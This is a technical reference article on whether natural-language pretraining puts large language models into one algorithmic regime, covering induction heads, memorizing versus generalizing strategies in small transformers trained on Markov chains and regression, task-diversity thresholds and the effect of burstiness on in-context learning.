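# Whether natural-language pretraining places large language models in a single algorithmic regime

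## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models are neural networks that continue text. Given the prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a model will very likely continue with "sat on the mat". It could copy the phrase from the prompt, or, if its training text contained this stock English example many times, complete it from memory without using the first sentence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence to illustrate copying, but a model that recalled the phrase would produce the same output.

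The question is whether pretraining on ordinary text leads a model to one algorithmic regime or several. It arises from experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. When researchers changed how varied or repetitive the training data were, the same network learned a different algorithm. Web text varies widely in both respects. Source code, news prose, tables and dialogue are each a subdistribution, a part of the training data with its own statistics, and a large model trains on all of them together.

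An experimenter can tell copying from recall only when the two give different answers. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) creates such cases by putting false statements in the prompt. In one item, a sentence places Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas, and the model is then asked which continent the ridge is on. A model that answers "Antarctica" is recalling, and one that answers "Americas" is copying. The models almost never gave the true answer when the false sentence sounded authoritative and the prompt included an instruction to copy the answer where possible. Adding a fixed vector to the internal activations of Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, restored the true answer on 66% of questions from one benchmark. Adding a vector a tenth as large in the opposite direction shifted answers from recall towards copying. The effects were much weaker in the study's one-billion-parameter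 model.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, instead compared two sets of prompts that produced the same output. The first set contained sentence openings after which Pythia models (a family of open research models) repeated a phrase endlessly. The second showed the models that phrase twice. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two attention heads contributed to the repetition in both cases, while a third was active only after the natural openings and a fourth only after the doubled phrases. These findings rest on estimates of what each head's output favours, which are weaker evidence than disabling the head and watching the behaviour change.

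### Pretraining, heads and circuits

In pretraining, developers split a large body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjust the network's weights so that it gives high probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ the procedure lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Only the probability of the right token enters into it. Copying lowers the loss and so does recall, so the objective alone does not determine which of them the network acquires.

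A transformer computes these probabilities in layers. It keeps a vector at each position in the text, and every layer adds two terms to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

with $h'_\ell$ the vector after the attention term has gone in. The attention term is the sum of several attention heads. Each head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at that position and every earlier one, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted sum of value vectors. Heads therefore carry information from one position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block applies the same nonlinear transformation at each position separately, and researchers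 often find factual recall there. Copying from the prompt has to pass through attention at some point, since nothing else moves information between positions. Recall can draw on any of the weights.

A circuit is a subgraph of this computation, made up of components and connections that together reproduce a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe one standard procedure for finding circuits, in which researchers fix a dataset of prompts that exercise the behaviour and then look for a minimal set of components that recovers the model's performance on that dataset. A circuit is therefore always defined relative to the inputs on which researchers found it. Whether it does the same work on other inputs is a separate question, and an important one for a model trained on text as varied as recipes and Python code.

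The best-known circuit completes repeated sequences. If the context contains token A followed by token B, and A then comes up again, the circuit raises the probability of B:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

An induction circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before it. The second, the induction head, uses that record to find the position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token, A. It attends to that position and promotes the token there, B. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text in which "Michael Jordan" has already occurred. The next "Michael" then leads to "Jordan" and not to "Jackson" or "Faraday", and the same rule would work for any other pair of tokens.

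Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens. This removes the ambiguity of the cat sentence, because a freshly drawn random sequence cannot be in the weights. In a large model, however, a head is called an "induction head" because of how it behaves on this one test, which does not establish that it has the two-step wiring. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They had causal evidence for small attention-only models but rated their evidence for large models as correlational. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* has since reported that the emergence of induction circuits during training is less closely tied than hypothesized to abstractive in-context learning, which goes beyond reproducing text from the prompt.

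### Learning in context and learning in weights

In-context learning means adapting to a task from information in the prompt, without changing the weights. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. Researchers measure in-context learning in at least two ways. Some show the model a few worked examples of a task and score its next answer. Others measure how much easier text becomes to predict as the context grows. Olsson and colleagues, for example, compare the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The second measure reflects everything in the context that helps prediction, from copied names to the topic, so two papers on "in-context learning" may have measured rather different things.

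A model that clearly uses its context can do so in more than one way. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on a small invented grammar. Each prompt assigned word endings to "small", "big", "one" and "many", showed three of the four combinations on made-up words, and asked for the fourth. In one example, composing the answer from the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*. Six models put at least 70% of the two candidates' combined probability on the copied form, eight put at most 30% there, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B composed. The task is contrived and compares models rather than kinds of text, but the results show that saying a model uses its context does not specify its algorithm.

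Models can also differ in how they use the evidence in their prompts. For example, a model might be trained on sequences that each come from rolling one of four loaded dice. A model with a memorizing strategy uses the rolls so far to identify the die, then predicts from the odds it has stored for that die. A model with a generalizing strategy tallies the rolls and predicts from the tally. Only the generalizing strategy works on a fifth die that was absent from training. Many papers call the two strategies retrieval and inference. Both strategies use the prompt, so a model that memorizes is not ignoring its context. Task diversity is the number and variety of dice or, more generally, of distinct tasks or data-generating processes in the training data.

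### Regimes, and two kinds of repetition

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment similar to the dice example. Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends on the one before, and varied the number of chains from 4 to 2,048. Four simple algorithms, two of the retrieval kind and two of the inference kind, could account for the trained models' predictions, and the experimental settings determined which of the four dominated. The paper uses the term "algorithmic phase" for a continuous range of settings in which the same algorithm dominates.

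A regime is a range of training conditions within which a trained model's behaviour matches one particular algorithm, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour. It is nearly the same as a phase, but narrower, because Park and colleagues also count context length among the settings that define a phase. A single trained network can therefore cross one of their phase boundaries just because the prompt gets longer, so anyone comparing a model's behaviour on code and on prose needs to hold prompt length constant.

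They concluded that findings about in-context learning should "not be deemed universal unless shown otherwise". They based this warning on networks with two layers and, in most runs, an alphabet of ten symbols. Their results are a good reason to doubt that one account fits every large model, but they are not yet evidence about what large models do.

Repetition in the data can mean two things. In-context repetition is the recurrence of a token sequence within one context window, as when a news report names the same minister eight times. Repeated data means that the model sees the same document many times over the course of training, as can happen when a hundred websites carry the same report. Only in-context repetition gives a copying mechanism something to copy, because duplicates seen earlier in training are not in the current context. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo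 and colleagues, 2025) models both. In its small networks, both made the relevant attention pattern appear sooner, but in different ways, and repetition across training samples brought a risk of overfitting in the more realistic architectures.

Burstiness is the tendency of an item to occur several times in one context and not at all in most others. The minister's name is bursty, but the word "the" is not, because it recurs in almost every context. Zucchet and colleagues use "burstiness" as another name for in-context repetition, but it is more useful to distinguish the two.

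### Three possible answers

The labels for the three answers below are this reference's own. A formula helps to separate them. Suppose that a model's predictions on an input $x$ from subdistribution $s$ are a weighted combination of a few candidate algorithms $a$:

$$p_{\text{model}}(x) \approx \sum_a w_a(s)\, p_a(x), \qquad w_a(s) \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a(s) = 1.$$

Under the one-regime view, the same single weight is close to 1 for every kind of text. Under the by-domain view, a single weight is also close to 1, but which one depends on $s$. Under the blended view, several weights are well above zero on the same input.

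| View | Behaviour | Circuits inside one model | Comparison across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-regime | A test that separates two algorithms gives the same verdict on code, news and dialogue | A circuit found on one kind of text also works on the others | Models trained on broadly similar web text share the algorithm, even if their mixtures differ somewhat |
| By-domain | The verdict changes with the kind of text | A circuit found on code loses much of its effect on prose | Models match on a given kind of text only if their training data put both in the same regime for it |
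| Blended | Predictions lie between those of the pure algorithms | Disabling one mechanism removes part of the behaviour and leaves the rest | Models may have the same mechanisms in different proportions |

Park and colleagues fitted a formula of this type to their small models, using one set of weights for all test sequences at a given stage of training, and the fit was almost exact. It would have been worse if the network had switched completely from one algorithm to another between sequences, unless the algorithms made the same predictions. This is evidence of blending in the outputs, but it does not prove that two separate circuits exist. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) gives an example of blending at the level of components. In large language models, token induction heads copy text verbatim while concept induction heads copy meanings, and the two work in parallel when the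 text is meaningful.

The views overlap more than the table suggests. A model could blend two algorithms everywhere but lean towards one of them on code, which would fit the blended view and partly fit the by-domain view. A model may also use different circuits to carry out the same algorithm on different kinds of text, in which case a purely behavioural test would favour a single regime and a circuit analysis would not.

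### Universality, and why interpretability researchers care

Universality is the hypothesis that independently trained models develop the same features (internal representations of concepts) and circuits. The 2020 essay *Zoom In* stated it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks" and offered only anecdotal support, from image networks. The claim is ambiguous because it could concern features, circuits or algorithms, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that researchers rarely distinguish these. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, possibly with different internal representations, from a strong form, in which the representations converge as well.

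Reverse-engineering a circuit is slow, and much of its value depends on the explanation holding for other models. *Zoom In* argues that if this universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Universality also matters for theory, because *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that behaviour common to many systems should depend mainly on what they share, and so should be simpler to describe than any one of them. For safety, universality matters because an intervention that steers one model's behaviour may fail on the next.

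Speaking of "the" circuit for a task, however, assumes that each model has only one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises the concern that if small networks trained on a single task can learn unrelated circuits, a large language model may hold many disjoint circuits for the same task at once. The paper's own results, on addition that wraps around as on a clock face, were more favourable to universality. If a model does hold several circuits for a task, a researcher might find an induction circuit in one model using repeated random tokens, search for it in a second model using Python code, and fail to find it even though both models contain it.

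## How task diversity decides which algorithm a small transformer learns

The claim that the variety of the training data determines which algorithm a network learns goes back to an experiment on linear regression. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of examples, each an input $x$ of eight random numbers followed by a target $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$. The hidden vector $w$, which defines the task, stayed the same within a sequence, and the network had to infer it from the earlier examples to predict the next target. Before training, the researchers drew a list of $N$ such vectors at random, and every training sequence used a vector from the list. They could raise $N$, up to about a million, without changing the total amount of training.

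There are two good ways to predict the next target. A memorizing network can go through the list, score each stored vector by its squared error $E_n$ on the examples so far, and average the vectors by score:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_n e^{-E_n/2\sigma^2}\, w_n}{\sum_n e^{-E_n/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A generalizing network can ignore the list and apply ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero:

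$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and targets seen so far. The first method is the best possible on vectors from the list. The second is the best possible on fresh vectors from the distribution that produced the list.

With up to about 64 tasks, the trained network behaved like the memorizing estimator and did badly on new vectors. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), where the effect of additional training reversed. Training on more sequences per task made the network less like ridge regression below the threshold and more like it above.

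The memorizing estimator always has the lower training loss, so it is surprising that the network learned a different method above the threshold. The researchers tested whether the network was using a blurred copy of the list because it could not store so many vectors precisely. They spread each stored vector into a cloud and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. At intermediate diversity, the network still performed better than this blurred estimator.

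The threshold depends on the network and on the problem. In a smaller network, with four layers instead of eight, the threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, and doubling the dimension of $w$ roughly doubled it. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar transition mathematically, letting the number of tasks grow in proportion to the input dimension. Its model is much simpler, a single attention layer without MLP blocks or the usual normalization of attention weights, so the transition does not require a deep network.

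### Four algorithms for a list of Markov chains

Regression differs from language modeling because the examples in a sequence can come in any order and the network outputs a number instead of probabilities for the next token. Park and colleagues also used a finite list of tasks, but made each task a Markov chain. They drew $N$ transition matrices at random, where the entry $T_n(i,j)$ gives the probability that chain $n$ moves from state $i$ to state $j$. For each training sequence, they picked one chain and ran it for 512 steps. They generated new sequences at every training step, so the network could memorize the chains but had almost no chance to memorize individual sequences.

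The four algorithms that they identified differ in what they count in the context and in how they use the counts. Suppose that the context has $t$ tokens and ends in state $i$. Let $c_j$ be the number of times that state $j$ has occurred, $c_{ij}$ the number of times that $j$ came directly after $i$, and $k$ the number of states. The generalizing algorithms turn counts directly into predictions:

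$$p_{\text{single}}(j) = \frac{c_j}{t}, \qquad p_{\text{pair}}(j \mid i) = \frac{1 + c_{ij}}{k + \sum_{j'} c_{ij'}}.$$

The added 1 and $k$ are add-one smoothing, which keeps a transition that has not yet occurred from getting probability zero.

The memorizing algorithms use the counts to work out which stored chain produced the context. They give each chain a likelihood $\mathcal{L}_n$ and average the chains' predictions accordingly:

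$$p_{\text{mem}}(j \mid i) = \frac{\sum_n P_n\, \mathcal{L}_n\, T_n(i,j)}{\sum_n P_n\, \mathcal{L}_n},$$

where $P_n$ is the share of training sequences that come from chain $n$. The single-token version uses $\mathcal{L}_n = \prod_j \pi_n(j)^{c_j}$, where $\pi_n(j)$ is the fraction of time that chain $n$ spends in state $j$ in the long run. The pair version uses $\mathcal{L}_n = \prod_{i,j} T_n(i,j)^{c_{ij}}$. Both predict from stored transition probabilities, so even the single-token version needs the full matrices in the weights.

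### A worked example with two states

In a simple example, the training list has two equally common chains over states 1 and 2. Chain A stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and chain B with probability 0.3. Given the context 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, how likely is the next state to be 2?

Two of the five tokens are 2s, so single-token generalizing gives 0.40. Pair generalizing uses only the tokens that followed earlier 2s. There is one such token, and it is a 2, so smoothing turns one out of one into $(1+1)/(2+1) = 0.67$.

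Single-token memorizing gives the two chains equal weight, because both spend half their time in each state, and it predicts $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60$. Pair memorizing uses the transitions in the context, which are three stays and one switch. These have probability $0.9^3 \times 0.1 = 0.0729$ under A and $0.3^3 \times 0.7 = 0.0189$ under B. Chain A therefore gets a weight of 0.794, and the prediction is $0.794 \times 0.9 + 0.206 \times 0.3 = 0.78$.

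The two pair algorithms' predictions differ by only 0.11 here, which would be hard to detect in a network that follows either algorithm imperfectly. A long context from a chain outside the training list separates them better. Suppose the new chain stays put with probability 0.5. Pair generalizing converges to 0.5, which is correct. Pair memorizing can only combine the predictions of A and B. One stay plus one switch has likelihood $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ under A and $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ under B, so after ten of each, B is favored by nearly 5,000 to 1. More context strengthens the preference for B, and the prediction settles at 0.3, which is wrong. If the new chain stayed put with probability 0.7, A would be favored instead and the prediction would settle at 0.9.

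| Algorithm | Probability of a 2 after 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | Probability of staying, after a long context from the new chain (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token generalizing | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Single-token memorizing | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Pair generalizing | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Pair memorizing | 0.78 | 0.3 |

Single-token generalizing also reaches 0.5, but only because this chain is equivalent to tossing a fair coin. The example illustrates the formulas and does not predict what a network would learn from two chains. When Park and colleagues trained on two-state chains, pair generalizing almost never became the dominant algorithm, even with 2,048 chains on the list, presumably because a two-by-two matrix is easy to store.

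### Which algorithm dominates when

Park and colleagues devised two tests to find out which algorithm a trained network was using. In the first, they shuffled the tokens of a context, which preserves single-token counts but changes pair counts, and measured how much the predictions changed. In the second, they gave the network sequences from a new chain and reconstructed the transition matrix implied by its predictions. If that matrix was closer to the training matrices than to a fresh random set of the same size, the network was relying on stored chains.

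Networks memorized when trained on few chains and generalized when trained on many. With enough training and variety, they all came to rely on pairs. In between, a network's behavior changed during training. With 128 chains, the error on unseen chains dropped sharply at about 600 training steps and then rose slowly, while performance on the training chains did not get worse. The network had learned to generalize and was losing the ability, which researchers call transient in-context learning.

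Choices unrelated to the data also moved the boundaries. In a network four times wider, pair generalizing required 1,024 chains, sixteen times as many. When each token encoded the latest transition as well as the current state, the single-token memorizing phase disappeared because the network no longer needed attention to collect pairs. Any claim that a given number of tasks produces a generalizing network is therefore incomplete without the network's size and tokenizer.

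### The circuit behind each phase

The results so far concern only the models' outputs. Later work has reused the same set-up. For instance, *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) trains the same architecture on 4 to 2,048 chains. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside the networks. They treated the two-layer transformer as a graph of attention and MLP blocks, replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average, and measured how much the predictions changed. This gave them a circuit for each of the four phases.

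The single-token circuits are simple. In the generalizing circuit, the first attention layer attends almost evenly to the context, which amounts to counting states, and the first MLP block turns the counts into a prediction. The current state has essentially no effect on the prediction. The memorizing circuit also starts by attending almost evenly to the context, but it combines the result with the current state, and both MLP blocks help retrieve a stored transition matrix.

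In both pair circuits, the first attention layer attends to the previous token, so each position carries a pair of neighbouring states. The circuits differ in the second attention layer. In pair generalizing, this layer works as an induction head, except that it averages over everything that followed the current state earlier in the context instead of promoting a single token.

In pair memorizing the second layer does no such matching. It spreads its attention over the whole context and averages an encoding $\lambda$ of every neighbouring pair. The second MLP block then converts this average, together with the current state, into a prediction:

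$$\varphi = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{m} \lambda(x_{m-1}, x_m), \qquad p = \psi(x_t, \varphi).$$

Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi$ a task vector and the whole circuit a task recognition head. The encoding $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear because averaging a linear encoding would preserve only single-token counts. The first MLP block provides this nonlinearity.

They then tested this interpretation by running the network on a sequence from one chain and replacing its task vector with one from a different chain. The network then predicted with the second chain's transition matrix, although every token in its context came from the first. This intervention is better evidence than a match between outputs and a formula, because it shows which internal quantity controls the choice of stored chain.

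A researcher who looked only for induction heads would miss this mechanism. The memorizing network's first layer contains the previous-token attention that an induction circuit needs, but the network lacks the head that completes the circuit.

### Two thresholds, and temporary generalization between them

The circuits also help to explain why diversity matters. Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds where a single one might seem enough.

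The lower threshold was about 94 chains, which fits the change Park and colleagues saw between 64 and 128. Every network started with single-token generalizing. Below 94 chains, it then memorized the chains, and above 94 it abruptly formed an induction head. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race between memorizing and forming the induction head. The induction head forms after about the same number of training steps regardless of the number of chains, whereas memorizing takes longer the more chains there are.

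A small lead in this race can decide it. Suppose that the prediction combines two circuits $a$ and $b$:

$$p \approx \vartheta\, p_a + (1-\vartheta)\, p_b.$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ whenever circuit $a$ gives the correct next token a higher probability than $b$ does. The learning signal that reaches $a$'s own weights is proportional to $\vartheta$, while $b$'s is proportional to $1-\vartheta$. The circuit that is ahead therefore learns faster, and the other gets too little signal to develop, even if it would eventually have become the better predictor.

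Two interventions support the account. Slowing only the learning of previous-token attention, with the architecture unchanged, roughly doubled the threshold. Feeding the chain's true identity to the second MLP block, which makes memorizing easier, raised it about tenfold. In 64 runs at 94 chains with different random seeds, some networks formed the induction head early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Near this threshold, two networks with the same architecture and the same kind of training data can therefore learn different circuits, which poses a problem for universality.

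It is less obvious why the induction head starts to form, because the loss is almost flat around the single-token solution. Gibson and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with eight parameters apart from its position weights, and traced the start to weak regularities in the data. In a random chain, for example, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to be the one before the current state, and that alone can tilt the network towards attending one position back. The theory also predicts how the head's formation slows as sequences get longer. This prediction held for networks trained with simple gradient descent but failed for more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings.

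Between the thresholds, a network that first learns to generalize will switch to memorizing if it is trained long enough. Recognizing one of a few hundred known chains takes fewer tokens than estimating a ten-by-ten table from scratch, so memorizing reaches a lower loss on the training chains. Gibson and colleagues interpret this switch as a form of overfitting. It happens later when there are more training chains.

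They extrapolated from the growth in the delay to an upper threshold of about 7,000 chains, beyond which the delay would become infinite. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network memorized, gave about 5,000. They suggest that storage capacity sets the limit. In a minimal model of the task recognition head, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP block cut the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding one to the first made little difference. The hard step therefore seems to be turning a task vector back into the right transition matrix. The upper threshold is less certain than the lower one because the loss was still falling slowly in the networks trained on longer lists, and no finite training run can establish that the delay is infinite.

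### One behaviour from two mechanisms

In the trained networks, the task recognition head served to memorize, but Gibson and colleagues found that the same design can also generalize. If the task vector can hold all $k^2$ transition probabilities (100 numbers for ten states) and the list of chains is long enough, the second MLP block can read the transition statistics directly from the vector. The network's predictions then approach those of pair generalizing, even though it has no induction head.

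They showed this in the minimal model and in the full transformer, where they prevented an induction head from forming by making the second attention layer spread its attention evenly. The usual four phases still appeared when the network's internal vectors had about 100 dimensions. Their standard networks, which had 64 dimensions and no such constraint, did form an induction head. The second route to generalization is therefore possible, but so far it has appeared only where the researchers blocked the first.

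Even so, it limits what each kind of evidence can establish. A network that predicts well on unseen chains might be using an induction head or a task vector, and one with a task recognition head might be memorizing or generalizing. The content of the task vector would distinguish memorizing from generalizing. In the memorizing networks, simple linear readouts suggested that the vector encoded how probable each stored chain was, not the transition counts.

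### Predicting the algorithm from loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, took the opposite approach and tried to predict a network's strategy without opening it up. They model its output as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor $M$ and a generalizing predictor $G$. The weight on $M$ is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where $\eta$ depends on the number of tasks $N$ and the number of training steps $\tau$:

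$$\eta = \underbrace{\gamma\, \tau^{1-\alpha}\,\bigl[L_G(N) - L_M(N)\bigr]}_{\text{advantage in loss}} - \underbrace{\ln 2\,\bigl[K_M(N)^\beta - K_G(N)^\beta\bigr]}_{\text{cost in complexity}}.$$

$L$ is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and $K$ is its complexity, ideally the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate that length exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data and used the resulting file size.

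The memorizing program has to contain the list of tasks, so its complexity grows with $N$. At the start of training $\tau$ is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network generalizes. As $\tau$ grows, the advantage in loss accumulates until $\eta$ passes zero and memorizing takes over. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the time of the switch:

$$\tau^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\bigr)}{\gamma\,(L_G - L_M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

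A longer list raises the numerator and shrinks the denominator, and the exponent is greater than one. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time. The formula therefore implies that generalization lasts disproportionately longer as tasks are added, and Wurgaft and colleagues observed this in their networks.

They tested the account on drawing balls from urns, linear regression and a classification task, across 72 variations of network and data with 11 training runs each. For each variation, they fitted three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and used the same values for all 11 runs at every stage of training. The predictions matched the networks' outputs closely, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression, 92% agreement for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The predictions also held for runs they had left out of the fitting.

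The account's weak point is its measure of complexity, because the size of a compressed file is only a rough guide to what is hard for a transformer to learn. In three of the classification variations, the researchers had to multiply the generalizing program's size by five to get a good fit. The account also covers only two predictors at a time, and they had not yet extended it to the four algorithms of the Markov task.

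The experiments mostly agree on the effect of network size. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the complexity penalty $\beta$ shrank as the MLP blocks got wider, so wider networks memorized more. This fits the sixteenfold shift that Park and colleagues saw in wider networks. Raventós and colleagues also found that extra capacity raised the threshold of their small network, although widening the larger one had no effect. It would be naive to extrapolate from these results that very large models mainly memorize, because those models must also divide their capacity among many kinds of data.

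Researchers disagree more about whether generalization ever becomes permanent. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above their threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, the outputs approached the generalizing predictor during training but approached the memorizing one faster, so they expect a long enough run to end in memorizing. However, they used far fewer tasks than the 16,384 at which the original threshold began, and the two groups trained different networks, so the result challenges the earlier reasoning more than the earlier data. Under the formula, generalization can still be permanent in practice. If the two predictors give nearly the same outputs on the training tasks, $L_G - L_M$ is close to zero and $\tau^*$ can exceed any realistic training run.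 Gibson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion based on limited storage.

### What a weighted mix of algorithms means

Park and colleagues fitted their almost exact mixture of the four algorithms before there was a theory to predict its weights, and they tracked those weights during training. With 64 chains, weight shifted from the single-token generalizing algorithm to the pair generalizing one, and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly towards the pair memorizing one. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no visible sign of the change.

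The pair algorithms make similar predictions on training chains, so a good fit there is fairly easy to achieve. Chains outside the training list are a better test because the algorithms' predictions differ on them. Weights fitted only on training chains correctly predicted when performance on these new chains would rise and when it would fall.

This supports the blended view, but mainly near the boundaries between phases, where blending is strongest. Well inside a phase, one weight dominates. Wurgaft and colleagues found that behaviour changes fastest near the boundaries, so relatively few training conditions produce an even mix. Still, several of their networks, trained with a constant learning rate, levelled off at a mixture before fully switching to memorizing.

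Such a mixture is easy to miss. In the worked example, equal weights on the two pair algorithms predict 0.72 for the context 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, which a researcher could mistake for pair generalizing with a little error. After the long context from the new chain, the mixture predicts 0.4, clearly between 0.5 and 0.3. Park and colleagues also found some preliminary evidence inside the network. They could reconstruct the training matrices from MLP neurons when the network was memorizing, including after it had returned to memorizing, but not while it was in the pair-generalizing phase. An accident of curve fitting would not explain why this changed as the mixture weights shifted.

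### What the Markov task leaves out

In all these experiments, the researchers specified the list of tasks, and the thresholds are counts of tasks on that list. No such list exists for web text. Raventós and colleagues noted that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks or measure its diversity. Each programming language, each library, or each author's style could count as a task. The choice could change the number of tasks, $N$, by orders of magnitude and put the same corpus on either side of a threshold.

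The tasks are also equally likely and of one kind. Every chain comes from the same random distribution, so the training data contain no subdistributions and the experiments cannot test the by-domain view. In natural text, a few patterns are very common and most are rare, and competition between circuits might have a different outcome for each pattern. The number of tasks alone would then be a poor measure of diversity.

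These Markov chains use only ten symbols, while a language model has tens of thousands of tokens. A full table of pair probabilities would need the square of that number of entries, and any context would leave most of them empty. A Markov chain of this kind also has no structure to learn beyond pair counts. Gibson and colleagues expect networks to take further steps, to triples and longer patterns, when those patterns help predict the data and the network is deep enough.

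Finally, each sequence contains exactly one task, whereas a web page may open with prose, quote some code and end in a comment thread. Suppose a context contains 20 transitions typical of chain B (6 stays, 14 switches) followed by 20 typical of chain A (18 stays, 2 switches). Pair memorizing uses a likelihood that ignores the order of the transitions, and over all 40 it favours B by more than 100 to 1. The algorithm would therefore predict about a 0.3 chance of staying when the correct value is 0.9. Pair generalizing would predict roughly 0.6. A network trained on sequences like this would do better to give recent tokens more weight than old ones, which none of the four algorithms does.

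## How burstiness, frequency skew and repetition shift a model between context and memory

Every context in the Markov experiments contained ample evidence about its chain, but in natural text the context may not include the item the model has to predict. This and the uneven frequency of items affect how much a network gains during training from copying and how much from recall.

### Burstiness

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why language models learn in context without being trained to. They trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the network had to predict. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every character kept the same label throughout training.

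Chan and colleagues varied burstiness by changing the share of bursty sequences. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could either copy the label from the context or recall it from memory. A second character also appeared three times, which kept the network from succeeding by giving the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were drawn at random, and the answer was almost never in the context.

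They then tested the two abilities separately. The context test used characters that the network had never seen, with 0 and 1 as randomly assigned labels, so the weights could not contain the answer. The memory test used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the examples. More burstiness in training improved the context score and lowered the memory score. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. The resulting drop in exposures per character does not explain the weaker memory, because the network with 1,600 characters memorized much more slowly even when each character had been seen equally often. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, never scored above chance on the context test.

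Burstiness in this experiment combines two properties. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) points out that in a bursty sequence, a pair recurs more often and its first item predicts the second more reliably. In text, a word can recur often without reliably predicting the next one. A news report may repeat "the" forty times with a different noun after it each time, so a copying mechanism would help little in predicting the noun.

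### What burstiness changes in training, and what it leaves alone

The trade-off between context and memory follows from the loss. When a network assigns probability $p$ to the correct token, the training signal that raises that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. If recall already gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, only a hundredth of the maximum signal remains to train a copying circuit.

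Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, worked this out for attention-only transformers that complete token pairs, as in "ab, gh, ab, g → h". Common tokens have a usual partner that the network can memorize, and rare tokens do not. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries about rare tokens, and $f_v$ the share of common queries where the context shows an unusual partner, as when "Baker" and not "Turing" follows "Alan". Once the network has memorized the usual partners, the average gradient $g$ that trains the copying circuit shrinks to

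$$g_{\text{with recall}} \approx \bigl[f_r + (1-f_r)f_v\bigr]\, g_{\text{without recall}}.$$

With 5% rare queries and 5% unusual partners, the factor is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.10$, so copying receives about a tenth of the signal. With 50% rare queries, it receives about half. Burstiness strengthens the signal for copying. If the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context, its occurrences all push the weights the same way while the irrelevant pairs cancel out on average, so the gradient grows in proportion to $b$.

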